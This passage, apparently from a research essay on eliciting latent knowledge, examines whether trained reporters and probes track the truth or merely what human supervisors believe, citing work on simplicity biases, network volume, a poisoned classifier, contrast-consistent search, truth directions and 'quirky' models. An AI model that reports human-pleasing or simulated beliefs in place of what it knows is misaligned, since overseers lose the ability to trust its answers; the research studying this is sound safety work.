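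Christiano has suggested in discussion that it may not. If "knowledge" means only what the predictor uses to lower its loss, Christiano hopes that the honest reporter is no more complex than the predictor plus some amount h that depends only on the human's model. Applied to circuit size, this would mean

c(f+) ≤ c(M−H) + c(H) + h.

The circuit distillation prior would then favour honesty whenever c(H) + h is less than c(f−). All three quantities concern people, so the predictor's size would no longer matter. In the numerical example, the honest reporter of size 200 could exist only if h were at least 120. But this bound is only hoped for, and the 2021 report regards the worst cases as those where translation is more complex than the predictor itself.

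An unfamiliar model of the world may be a bigger problem than a large one. The 2021 report describes a hypothetical AI that makes long-term forecasts from unfamiliar principles of sociology, without representing any individual's beliefs. The report's most worrying case is an AI whose internal models people wouldn't recognise as abstractions at all.

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's hidden variables can be translated into another's if both agents have learned to model the same observations. Roughly, a variable must account for all the dependence between different parts of the observations, and each part alone must be enough to reveal the variable's value. The guarantee survives small departures from these conditions. The paper also points to evidence that humans and AI systems often form similar concepts. But a theft that leaves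 no trace on camera seems unlikely to satisfy the second condition, and even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, it may not be shorter than a simulation of a human.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a simplicity argument about a related danger: a preference for short theories works against theories with hidden agendas, because an agenda takes extra bits to describe. This argument applies when the dishonest theory is an honest one with an agenda added. A human simulator can leave out the translation that an honest reporter needs, so the honest reporter may take more bits to describe.

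In 2026, Bengio and colleagues bounded the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training loss, weighted by how likely each one is before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. They expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. This argument is less reassuring for reporters, because a simulator can coordinate all its errors by following a single rule, "answer as a person would".

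The labels alone can determine the translation if it is simple enough in form. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a linear translation, in which each human judgment is a weighted sum of features in the AI's model. If the cases that people understand correctly are varied enough, they determine the weights for all other cases.

With two features, for example, the reporter's answer is w1x1 + w2x2. Correct labels for the cases (1, 0) and (1, 1) determine both weights, but labels for (1, 0) and (2, 0) determine only w1, so a reporter that ignores the second feature fits them perfectly. If the second feature represents tampering that no person can detect, it may be zero in every case that people can label.

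## Which functions does neural network training favour?

Description length and circuit size are stand-ins for how often training produces each function. On small tasks, researchers have measured this more directly by drawing a network's weights at random and recording which functions result. They found that some functions that fit the data are enormously more likely than others. But almost all the tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data, and the honest reporter and the human simulator agree on those.

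### From weights to functions

Take a tiny network with two weights, w1 and w2, each of which can be −1, 0 or 1. The input x is either −1 or 1, and the network answers "yes" if w1 × w2 × x is positive and "no" otherwise. Five of the nine weight settings contain a zero, and with those the network always answers "no". Two settings produce "yes" only when x is 1, two produce "yes" only when x is −1, and none produces "yes" for both inputs.

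Now suppose the label for x = −1 is "no". Two of the functions this network can compute fit the label: "always no", and "yes only when x is 1". Each has a probability of 1/2 if we count functions, but if we count weight settings, "always no" has a probability of 5/7 and the other function 2/7.

The parameter-function map links each setting of a network's weights to the function it computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) used this map to define a function's probability, P(f), as the share of random weight settings that compute f. They estimated P(f) for a network with seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Seven inputs can take 2^7 = 128 combinations of values, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions.

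If all functions were equally likely, even a sample of 10 billion weight settings would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In fact some functions came up again and again. The function in place r of the ranking had a probability close to

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r).

The most common function therefore had a probability of about 1%, and the thousandth most common about 0.001%. If the formula holds for the whole list, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. This range is an extrapolation, because a function with a probability far below one in 10 billion would not appear in the sample.

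The common functions were all simple, in the sense that a standard compression method could shorten their list of 128 outputs considerably. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a general result about maps with many inputs per output:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where K is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. This resembles the weighting by description length in the earlier examples, but it is only an upper limit. A complicated function can't be common, whereas a simple one may still be rare. A short description of a human simulator therefore doesn't guarantee that many weight settings compute it.

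### Does gradient descent follow these probabilities?

Gradient descent could still favour quite different functions from random sampling. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

- P_B(f | S) is the share of f among all random weight settings that fit S. It equals P(f) divided by the total probability of the functions that fit. In the tiny network, these are the values 5/7 and 2/7.
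- P_SGD(f | S) is the share of successful training runs that end with f.

In their main experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using 10,000 training images. They counted two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same answers on 100 test images, which allows 2^100 ≈ 10^30 different functions. They trained the network a million times to estimate P_SGD. To estimate P_B, they took a million samples from a Gaussian process, which describes very wide random networks. Belrose had suggested this description to Hubinger.

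The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. For the common functions, the two probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random ones. Results were similar for film reviews, radar measurements and photographs of clothing, and for several variants of gradient descent.

This is good evidence that most of the preference for functions that generalise doesn't come from gradient descent. It is weaker evidence about which of two functions with similar probabilities training would favour. If random sampling made a simulator three times as likely as an honest reporter, a tenfold discrepancy could reverse the order. Mingard and colleagues also couldn't measure P_SGD for functions with many test errors, because training never produced them.

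A more basic limitation is that the experiment counts two networks as the same function if they agree on all 100 test images, even if they differ on other inputs. If the test items were 100 easy questions about the diamond, the honest reporter and the simulator would count as one function in the ranking.

### How strong is the preference?

The earlier examples of weighting by simplicity assumed that each extra bit halves a function's probability. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, compared networks with stronger and weaker biases toward simple functions. They again used seven yes/no inputs, but with a ten-layer network, and weakened the bias by increasing the spread of the random starting weights. They trained each version on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested it on the other 64.

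With a spread of 1, the network did well when the target function was simple. With a spread of 8, it did much worse and usually learned functions more complicated than the target. Even then, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average one.

The same cancellation as in the line example explains this. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, but in the network with a spread of 1 the probability of each falls roughly as 2^−K, so every level of complexity has a similar total probability. In the other network the probability falls more slowly, so complicated functions are more likely as a group even though each one is very unlikely. Gradient descent didn't correct for this. A third learner, which picked uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit, did no better than chance.

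In the published version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard and colleagues say that the preference for simple functions "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions with complexity. That supports halving a function's probability for each extra bit of complexity, at least in small networks with ordinary starting weights.

### Guess and check

A more literal test is to use random sampling as the training method. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew complete sets of weights at random until one classified every training image correctly, which they call "guess and check". The resulting networks had similar accuracy on new images to networks trained in the ordinary way.

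Like Huang and colleagues, they argue that this happens because good solutions take up more space than bad ones among the weight settings that fit the training data. They call this the volume hypothesis. If it is true, almost any method that finds a fitting network would probably find a good one.

The experiments had to be small, because if each label ruled out half the candidates, 32 labels would require about 4 billion guesses. The network had just over 10,000 weights and learned to separate two classes of image from 2 to 32 examples. In slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues note that they compared only networks with similar training loss. Without that restriction, gradient descent would have done much better, because most of the guessed networks fit the labels by a narrow margin.

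Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attribute the similarity to an unsuitable choice of starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Starting weights this large produce very confident outputs, so the loss is tiny as soon as the labels fit, and gradient descent almost stops there. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks to tell the digits 0 and 7 apart from 16 examples:

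| Method | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, weights from −1 to 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Rescaling the starting weights doesn't help guess and check, because multiplying a whole layer by a positive number leaves this network's classifications unchanged. Peleg and Hein also found that wider networks improved gradient descent but had little effect on guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to gradient descent. Extra depth harmed both methods about equally, which suggests that the architecture causes the harm.

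*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network, guess and check generalises worse as width increases and better as depth increases. Both studies find that guess and check misses the benefit of width, but the effect of depth seems to vary with the task.

The amount of training data may explain much of the disagreement. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) studied networks whose weights are all −1 or 1, with training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. Guessing weights at random would take far too long at these sizes, so they used an algorithm from statistical physics that flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to combinations of training and test accuracy it has often visited. The record of visits gives an estimate of how many weight settings have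 each combination.

Pakman and colleagues found that gradient descent's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew, across three architectures and two datasets. They also cite experiments by Yang and colleagues on larger datasets, where typical random solutions often matched or outperformed carefully trained networks. If the trend continues, volume should be a reasonable guide for a reporter trained on many labels. But the largest of Pakman's networks had about 152,000 weights, so this is a long extrapolation.

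Pakman and colleagues raise a further objection to the volume hypothesis. Whether a network "generalises well" depends on the test as well as the training set, so the claim that good solutions occupy more space is incomplete without a specified test. This is especially a problem for reporters, because on a test with hard questions the honest reporter generalises perfectly if the answer key records the truth and badly if it records what people believe.

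### A theorem about random networks that fit

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, proved that random networks which fit their data usually generalise if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. They call the narrow network the teacher. Let p be the probability that a random network agrees with the teacher on essentially every input from the training distribution. If the number of training examples exceeds

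(−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε,

then a random network that fits them has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

Suppose p is 2^−1,000 and we want an error rate below 1% with 99% probability. Then −ln p is about 693 and 3 ln(200) is about 16, so roughly 71,000 examples are enough. This is because guess and check should find a network equivalent to the teacher after about 1/p guesses, and the number of examples needed to eliminate the bad candidates grows only with the logarithm of the number of guesses.

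It remains to show that p isn't too small. A wide network copies the teacher if some of its units have the teacher's weights and the connections into these from all other units are zero. The weights inside the disconnected part can take any value. If the copy fixes k weights, and each weight has Q possible values, p is at least Q^−k.

This partly answers the earlier worry about applying description length to networks, where no weights are obviously spare. Setting some weights to zero makes others spare, and these correspond to the unused bits at the end of a file. But the zeros count among the k fixed weights, and wider networks need more of them.

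In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the result to deep networks with continuous weights. A continuous weight has no chance of equalling a given value exactly, so they showed that the copy still works when every weight is slightly off. If a network of width w and depth d can explain the data, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. If someone alters m of the labels and the network has to fit those too, the limit rises to about W(wD + m)d/n.

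If all training questions are easy, the honest and human-simulating reporters both count as equivalent to the teacher, so the theorem implies nothing about hard questions.

The result on altered labels doesn't separate the reporters either. Suppose the altered labels are those for the m questions that people get wrong. A simulator that makes the same kinds of mistakes on new questions would be wrong about m/n of the time, which is within the limit.

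The copying argument suggests how to compare the two reporters. If each weight has 256 possible values and copying an honest reporter fixes 10 more weights than copying a simulator, the honest reporter's guaranteed share of weight settings is smaller by a factor of 256^10, or about 10^24. But these shares are only minimums, because networks may compute either reporter in many other ways that the argument doesn't count.

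### Measuring the space around one network

Guess and check is hopeless for language models. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, put the chance of drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about 1 in 10^360,000,000. They got this figure by measuring outwards from the trained network:

1. Start at the trained weights and choose a random direction.
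2. Move in a straight line until the network's output probabilities differ from the original ones by more than a small threshold, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions and average r^n, where n is the number of weights. Multiplying by a known constant gives the volume of the region.

Scherlis and Belrose call the result the local volume. Some weights, such as those attached to a pixel that is always blank, have no effect on any output, so the ordinary volume can be infinite. They therefore weight each point by how likely it is under the distribution of starting weights, which turns the volume into a probability.

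The main source of error is the exponent n. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a direction that extends 1% further than another contributes about 10^14,700 times as much to the average. Rare long directions therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a sample of 100 directions will probably miss them. Scherlis and Belrose report that the simple estimate is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. They improve it by sampling flat directions more often, using information that a common optimiser already stores about each weight, and correcting for the uneven sampling. The corrected estimates are larger and so probably more accurate, but the true value is unknown. The method also misses any part of the region that a straight line from the trained weights can't reach without leaving it.

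They applied it to image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of them poisoned using Huang and colleagues' method. The poisoned network ended training with a smaller local volume than the normal one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Its volume had been larger for much of training and fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. The difference was visible even on clean training images, which both networks classified equally well. Volume estimates are therefore a candidate test for reporters, although they would show which reporter is more complex rather than which is honest.

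Comparing single regions can also mislead. Fan and colleagues found that on a spiral classification task and on modular arithmetic, training reached smaller regions than those of networks trained on more data. They point out that a type of solution can be likely because it has many small regions, even if each is smaller than a rival's. Many small regions of simulators could likewise have more total volume than one larger honest region. Counting regions is legitimate here, but the argument also needs their volumes.

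Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, measures a related quantity. Let V(c) be the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is within c of its minimum. As c shrinks, V(c) shrinks roughly as c^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. In a network of N weights, λ is N/2 if the loss curves upwards in every direction, and redundant weights make it smaller.

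Suppose two reporters fit the labels equally well, with λ = 50 for one and λ = 52 for the other, and the constants in front are equal. At c = 0.01 the first has 10^4 times the volume of the second, and at c = 0.0001 it has 10^8 times. More data effectively requires a smaller c, so even a slight difference in λ can eventually determine which reporter has the larger volume. But at realistic values of c the constants may matter more than the exponents, which is one reason Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume itself.

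### Starting from a pretrained model

These experiments start from random weights, but developers would usually build a reporter by fine-tuning a model that already predicts the world or human text, so the relevant measure is centred on the pretrained weights. A function that random weights would almost never compute can be very likely under fine-tuning if the pretrained model already nearly computes it.

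A two-weight example shows how much this can change. Suppose the pretrained model represents two features: T, which is 1 if the diamond is there and −1 if not, and H, which is 1 if a person would think it is there and −1 if not. T has strength 2 and H has strength 1. The reporter computes

score = 2uT + vH

and answers "yes" if the score is positive. Fine-tuning adjusts only u and v, until the score is 1 for every "yes" label and −1 for every "no". On easy questions T and H are equal, so any u and v with 2u + v = 1 fit perfectly.

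If u and v start at 0, each step of gradient descent changes u twice as much as v, because T is twice as strong. Training ends at u = 0.4 and v = 0.2. On a hard question where the diamond is gone but looks safe, the score is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, so the reporter honestly answers "no". If the strengths were swapped, it would answer "yes".

Now suppose pretraining on human text has already set v to 0.8. Training then has only a small error to correct, and it ends at u = 0.08 and v = 0.84. The score on the same hard question is 0.68, so the reporter gives the human's wrong answer, even though the model represents the truth more strongly than the belief.

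Random sampling gives the same picture. Draw u and v from a bell curve around their starting values and keep the pairs that fit the easy labels. The share of these pairs that answer the hard question honestly depends on the centre and the spread:

| Starting weights | Spread of 1 | Spread of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| u = 0, v = 0 | 63% | 99.96% |
| u = 0, v = 0.8 | 35% | under 0.01% |

All four cases have the same labels, features and possible functions. A wide spread gives results closer to an even split, while with a narrow spread, which is more like light fine-tuning, the starting point almost entirely determines the result.

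The number of human viewpoints can matter in this model too. Suppose u and v again start at 0, T has strength 1.5, and the model separately represents the beliefs of several observers, each with strength 1. Gradient descent gives each feature influence in proportion to the square of its strength, so T gets 2.25 and each belief gets 1. If all the observers are wrong about the hard question, the reporter answers it honestly when there are one or two observers but dishonestly when there are three, because their combined influence then exceeds T's. The result depends on how many beliefs the model represents and how strongly, and has little to do with how many simulators one could define.

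Real fine-tuning often changes the features as well as the weights applied to them, so the example shows only that when two features fit equally well, the starting point can determine which one the network uses. Experiments with random starting weights suggest that the starting point matters in practice too. Peleg and Hein raised accuracy by almost 13 points by changing only the scale of the starting weights, and Mingard and colleagues made a network overfit in a similar way.

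No one appears to have published a measurement of the volumes of an honest reporter and a human simulator, around either random or pretrained weights. Scherlis and Belrose suggest a more direct quantity, the probability of drawing *starting* weights from which training leads to a given behaviour, and this would suit the comparison. For a fine-tuned reporter, measuring it would mean perturbing the pretrained weights slightly, training from each perturbed version, and recording how often the trained reporter answers hard questions truthfully.

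## How many probes of a language model fit the same data?

A probe is a much simpler reporter than a fine-tuned network, so researchers can list the probes that fit the data and see which one training produces. It estimates the probability that a text is true from a language model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing the text. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, so counting linear probes means counting directions.

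### Searching for truth without labels

Human labels can't separate an honest reporter from a human simulator, so one response is to do without them. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

For each yes/no question they give the model two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and its loss on the question is

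[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises uncertain answers. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The loss is zero for probabilities of 1 and 0, and also for 0 and 1. It therefore doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood, and Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate.

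Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a linear probe trained on labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when asked directly, but CCS stayed above 82%. So CCS doesn't merely repeat the model's output. However, people know the answers to all these questions, so a probe for human belief would score just as well.

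### A short list of candidates

Burns and colleagues expected few features of a language model besides truth to be consistent in the way truth is. Collin Burns has developed this into a counting argument *for* elicitation. On a typical question, a very capable model might represent whether a statement is true and whether a human would think so. There would be little reason for it to represent whether Bill Gates in particular would think so, unless it was prompted to. If there are only a few truth-like features, developers could find them one at a time, by searching for a consistent feature, then for another uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

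They would then need only enough information to choose from a short list. Burns expected this to take one to three bits, and thought that even ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would make little difference. One way to choose is to test the candidates on questions too hard for any human, where the feature for human belief should give probabilities near 50% and the feature for the model's own belief should give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

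This count covers only features the model computes, so it avoids the objection to counting every conceivable function. The proposed test is weaker because it relies on people being unsure about hard questions, whereas the person watching the SmartVault footage is confident and wrong. The argument also depends on Burns's hypothesis that the model represents the truth of statements nobody can check.

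### Any pattern of answers can fit

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that every way of answering the questions has a probe with the lowest possible consistency loss. The probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 where the answer is "yes", and does the reverse where it is "no", which makes both terms of the loss zero. With n questions, all 2ⁿ patterns of answers reach this minimum, so the loss alone doesn't narrow them down.

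A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ changes a probe's answer to one question. For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the original loss falls from 0.05 to 0.02. There is no good reason for the loss to differ, so Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version that gives both pairs the same loss. With this version, any probe can be turned into one that gives any desired answers at the same loss.

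As Farquhar and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that a linear probe can compute all these patterns, or that training would find them. But a linear probe may be able to compute most of them. Suppose there are 600 questions in one format, which makes 1,200 texts. If each text has 4,096 activations, as in the model GPT-J, the probe has more weights than there are texts. Unless the activations are redundant, it can get arbitrarily close to zero loss on every pattern except the two in which all the answers are the same. Subtracting the averages rules those two out.

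Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found the overfitting that this freedom allows. On new questions, the loss of CCS probes was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by answering 0.4 to everything. Yet the same probes classified most new questions correctly, so something other than the loss made training favour useful patterns among the 2⁶⁰⁰ available, rather than pick one arbitrarily.

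### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested which feature the methods find by adding competing features to the texts. They ran each method from 50 random starting points and compared CCS with two methods that ignore negation. The first, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the direction along which the activations vary most, and the second, k-means, sorts the activations into two clusters.

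In the first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the probe was supposed to learn whether each review was positive. They then added "Banana" to a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the others. Accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means separated the reviews by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

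In the second, the text included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion, regardless of the review. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear effect only when the text repeated the opinion emphatically.

The third experiment comes closest to the case of a human simulator. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt showed Alice answering some examples. She answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The prompt never gave her opinion on the final text. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies and were accurate on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer.

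The probes may not be reading a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a probe in the second experiment could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text.

The number of possible answers can't explain the change, because n reviews have 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers with or without "Banana". The added word changed which difference between the texts was most prominent in the activations. That changed how much weight training gave each pattern, and the probes followed the most prominent difference. The activations still contained information about the reviews, since probes trained on correct labels did well in every experiment.

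The consistency requirement seems to contribute little to CCS's results. CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would, and Scott Emmons analyzed the original results and found that a PCA method was 97–98% as effective as CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list of truth-like features is short. A model could use features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures, famous people and others to predict internet text. Neither they nor Burns counted such features in a model. But even two such features would be a problem if the one for human belief were more prominent.

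### Twenty directions, perhaps one function

Roger counted directions by training one CCS probe, then a second orthogonal (at right angles) to it, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on up to twenty. For UnifiedQA, accuracy fell only from 92% with the first probe to 91% with the second, and average accuracy declined only slightly over all twenty. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so Roger concluded that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits, far more than Burns had hoped.

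Burns replied that the twenty directions might all sort statements into the same two groups. If true and false statements form well-separated clusters, many different planes can separate them. In an example adapted from the comments on Roger's post, a model has 20 activations, all equal to 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Each activation by itself is a perfect probe, and so is the sum of any selection of them. These 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 probes all compute the same function from statements to true or false, much as Hubinger's programs with different comments all compute the same line.

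Those probes agree only on statements like the ones in the data. If a new kind of statement sets ten of the activations to 1 and the others to −1, ten of the twenty single-activation probes give one answer and ten give the other. Whether the directions count as one reporter or many therefore depends on how the probes answer questions outside the data.

Roger also found that a single direction, the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, held all the linearly available information. Removing it reduced accuracy to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there was only one truth-like feature. But a commenter got the same result with artificial data containing two independent informative directions, so the result may be due more to linear algebra than to anything about language models.

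Training also favored some candidates over others. Ten runs on the same dataset, from different starting points, produced probes that pointed in roughly the same direction. Many directions were somewhat informative even before training. On some easy datasets, random probes averaged 75% accuracy when Roger, like Burns and colleagues, chose the better of the two ways to read a probe's output (high means true, or high means false).

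### When a probe learns "not"

The most prominent difference can also be grammatical. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) applied CCS to LLaMA 30B, using simple factual sentences and their negations. One of the probes had a loss of only 0.003 but an accuracy of 57%. It had learned to detect the word "not", giving sentences without it an average probability of 0.99 and sentences with it 0.01, though only about half of each group were true.

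Subtracting the averages should have kept the probes from detecting this difference, but these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can detect differences that remain when the averages are equal. Better normalisation might remove those differences too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once a method removes the most prominent feature, the next most prominent one is not necessarily knowledge.

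Training with labels didn't solve the problem. Probes trained on true and false statements about other subjects scored 81–83% on scientific facts but only 37–41% on negated ones. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised the score on negated scientific facts to just 53–60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann list other properties that could pass for truth on such data, including "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "believed by person X". They also show that tests of probabilistic coherence would not exclude most of them. For any statement x and property P,

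Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1.

A probe could therefore achieve perfect consistency by scoring the plain sentence as "true and commonly believed" and the negated one as "false or not commonly believed". This probe is contrived because it applies a different rule to each sentence. A probe for a person's beliefs can apply the same rule to both and pass the negation test as easily as a probe for truth, because people with settled opinions normally reject the negation of a statement they believe.

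### Newer methods still follow prominence

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with an exact solution. Accuracy is similar, but the resulting probe no longer depends on random starting weights. This removes the kind of randomness that determined whether a probe matched Alice's opinion, but the method still doesn't favor truth over other consistent features.

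*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests whether a method can recover a preference without external labels when that preference is unlikely to be salient to the model. In each pair of poems, the one containing the word "sun" counted as better, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. The method's accuracy was no higher than chance.

In 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual test datasets are too easy, partly because no feature in them is more prominent than truth. They built some datasets in which another feature is more prominent than truth, others with unbalanced training sets, and others containing questions to which the model has no well-defined answer. No technique they tried was reliable on any of these challenges, including techniques that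 train on easy questions with the aim of getting good answers on hard ones. Combining techniques helped only partly.

### Is there one direction for truth?

Probes trained on labels raise the same problem when the subject changes. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

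Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on cases where the model had dropped its own answer for one the user preferred, or where the prompt asked it to play a dishonest person. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each. So a general direction exists, but training on ordinary facts alone doesn't select it.

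Ying and colleagues extracted five mutually orthogonal directions that worked across all domains. After removing these and others shared by several domains, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance elsewhere.

Ying and colleagues' geometry also shows why a raw count of directions misleads. The usual measure of similarity between two probes is the cosine of the angle between their weights. This ignores how much each activation varies, although activations that hardly vary hardly affect the answers. Ying and colleagues therefore weight each direction by how much the data vary along it. Suppose one activation has a variance of 100 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a variance of 0.01. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) seem almost opposite by their ordinary cosine of −0.92, but they give nearly identical answers, and their weighted cosine is 0.995.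 In the experiments, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between domains, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

Some of the disagreement about negation comes from which layers researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were nearly perfect on such sentences but had an AUROC of about 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, they worked on both. The choice of layer can't fully explain the probe failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found, which occurred in the last few layers of a different model.

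Probes could do poorly on harder questions even in later layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country, and it scored 0.57 when tested on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations contained the information, but in a form the first probe couldn't use.

Rewording the questions can be enough to make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an honesty direction that scored almost perfectly on the original questions in five model architectures. On paraphrases, including ones that only substituted words, it scored between 0.52 and 0.59.

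Testing a probe on new wording and new subjects can show that it learned something superficial, but won't necessarily show that it learned the prescribed answer instead of the truth. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe fitted only where a model complies with instructions cannot distinguish the two, even if truth is still linearly recoverable, and more tests of the same kind don't reveal the ambiguity. Telling them apart requires cases where the true and prescribed answers differ, just as telling an honest reporter from a human simulator requires cases where their answers differ.

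## When truth and the supervisor's belief differ, which do trained models follow?

Researchers can create cases where the truth and the supervisor's belief differ by choosing questions they know the answers to and giving the model a supervisor that gets some of them wrong. The supervisor may be a weaker model, a mistaken rule or a simulated evaluator who is easily persuaded. The results are mixed, and in several of these experiments the alternative to the truth was something other than the beliefs of whoever supplied the labels.

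### Models that give Bob the wrong answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a plausible but mistaken rule when it mentioned Bob.

They then trained linear probes on the activations for Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set, and tested them on Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. The correct answer and the model's output are normally the same for Alice, so a probe could learn to detect either, but they often differ for Bob.

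To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each one closed. The floor was a probe trained on Bob's labels, which had an AUROC of 0.53 on Bob's hard questions. The ceiling was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, which scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method scored 0.79, so it closed

(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76

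of the gap, or 75% before rounding. The best result was 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training questions. Arbitrary answers would have scored about 0.5.

The average hides large differences between the sets of questions:

| Question | When Bob says "yes" | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Is this city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Its longitude is above zero | 92% |
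| Is this review positive? | It contains a word from a list of positive words | 92% |
| Is this sum correct? | The first digit is one too high | 81% |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | It appears in the accompanying passage | 40% |

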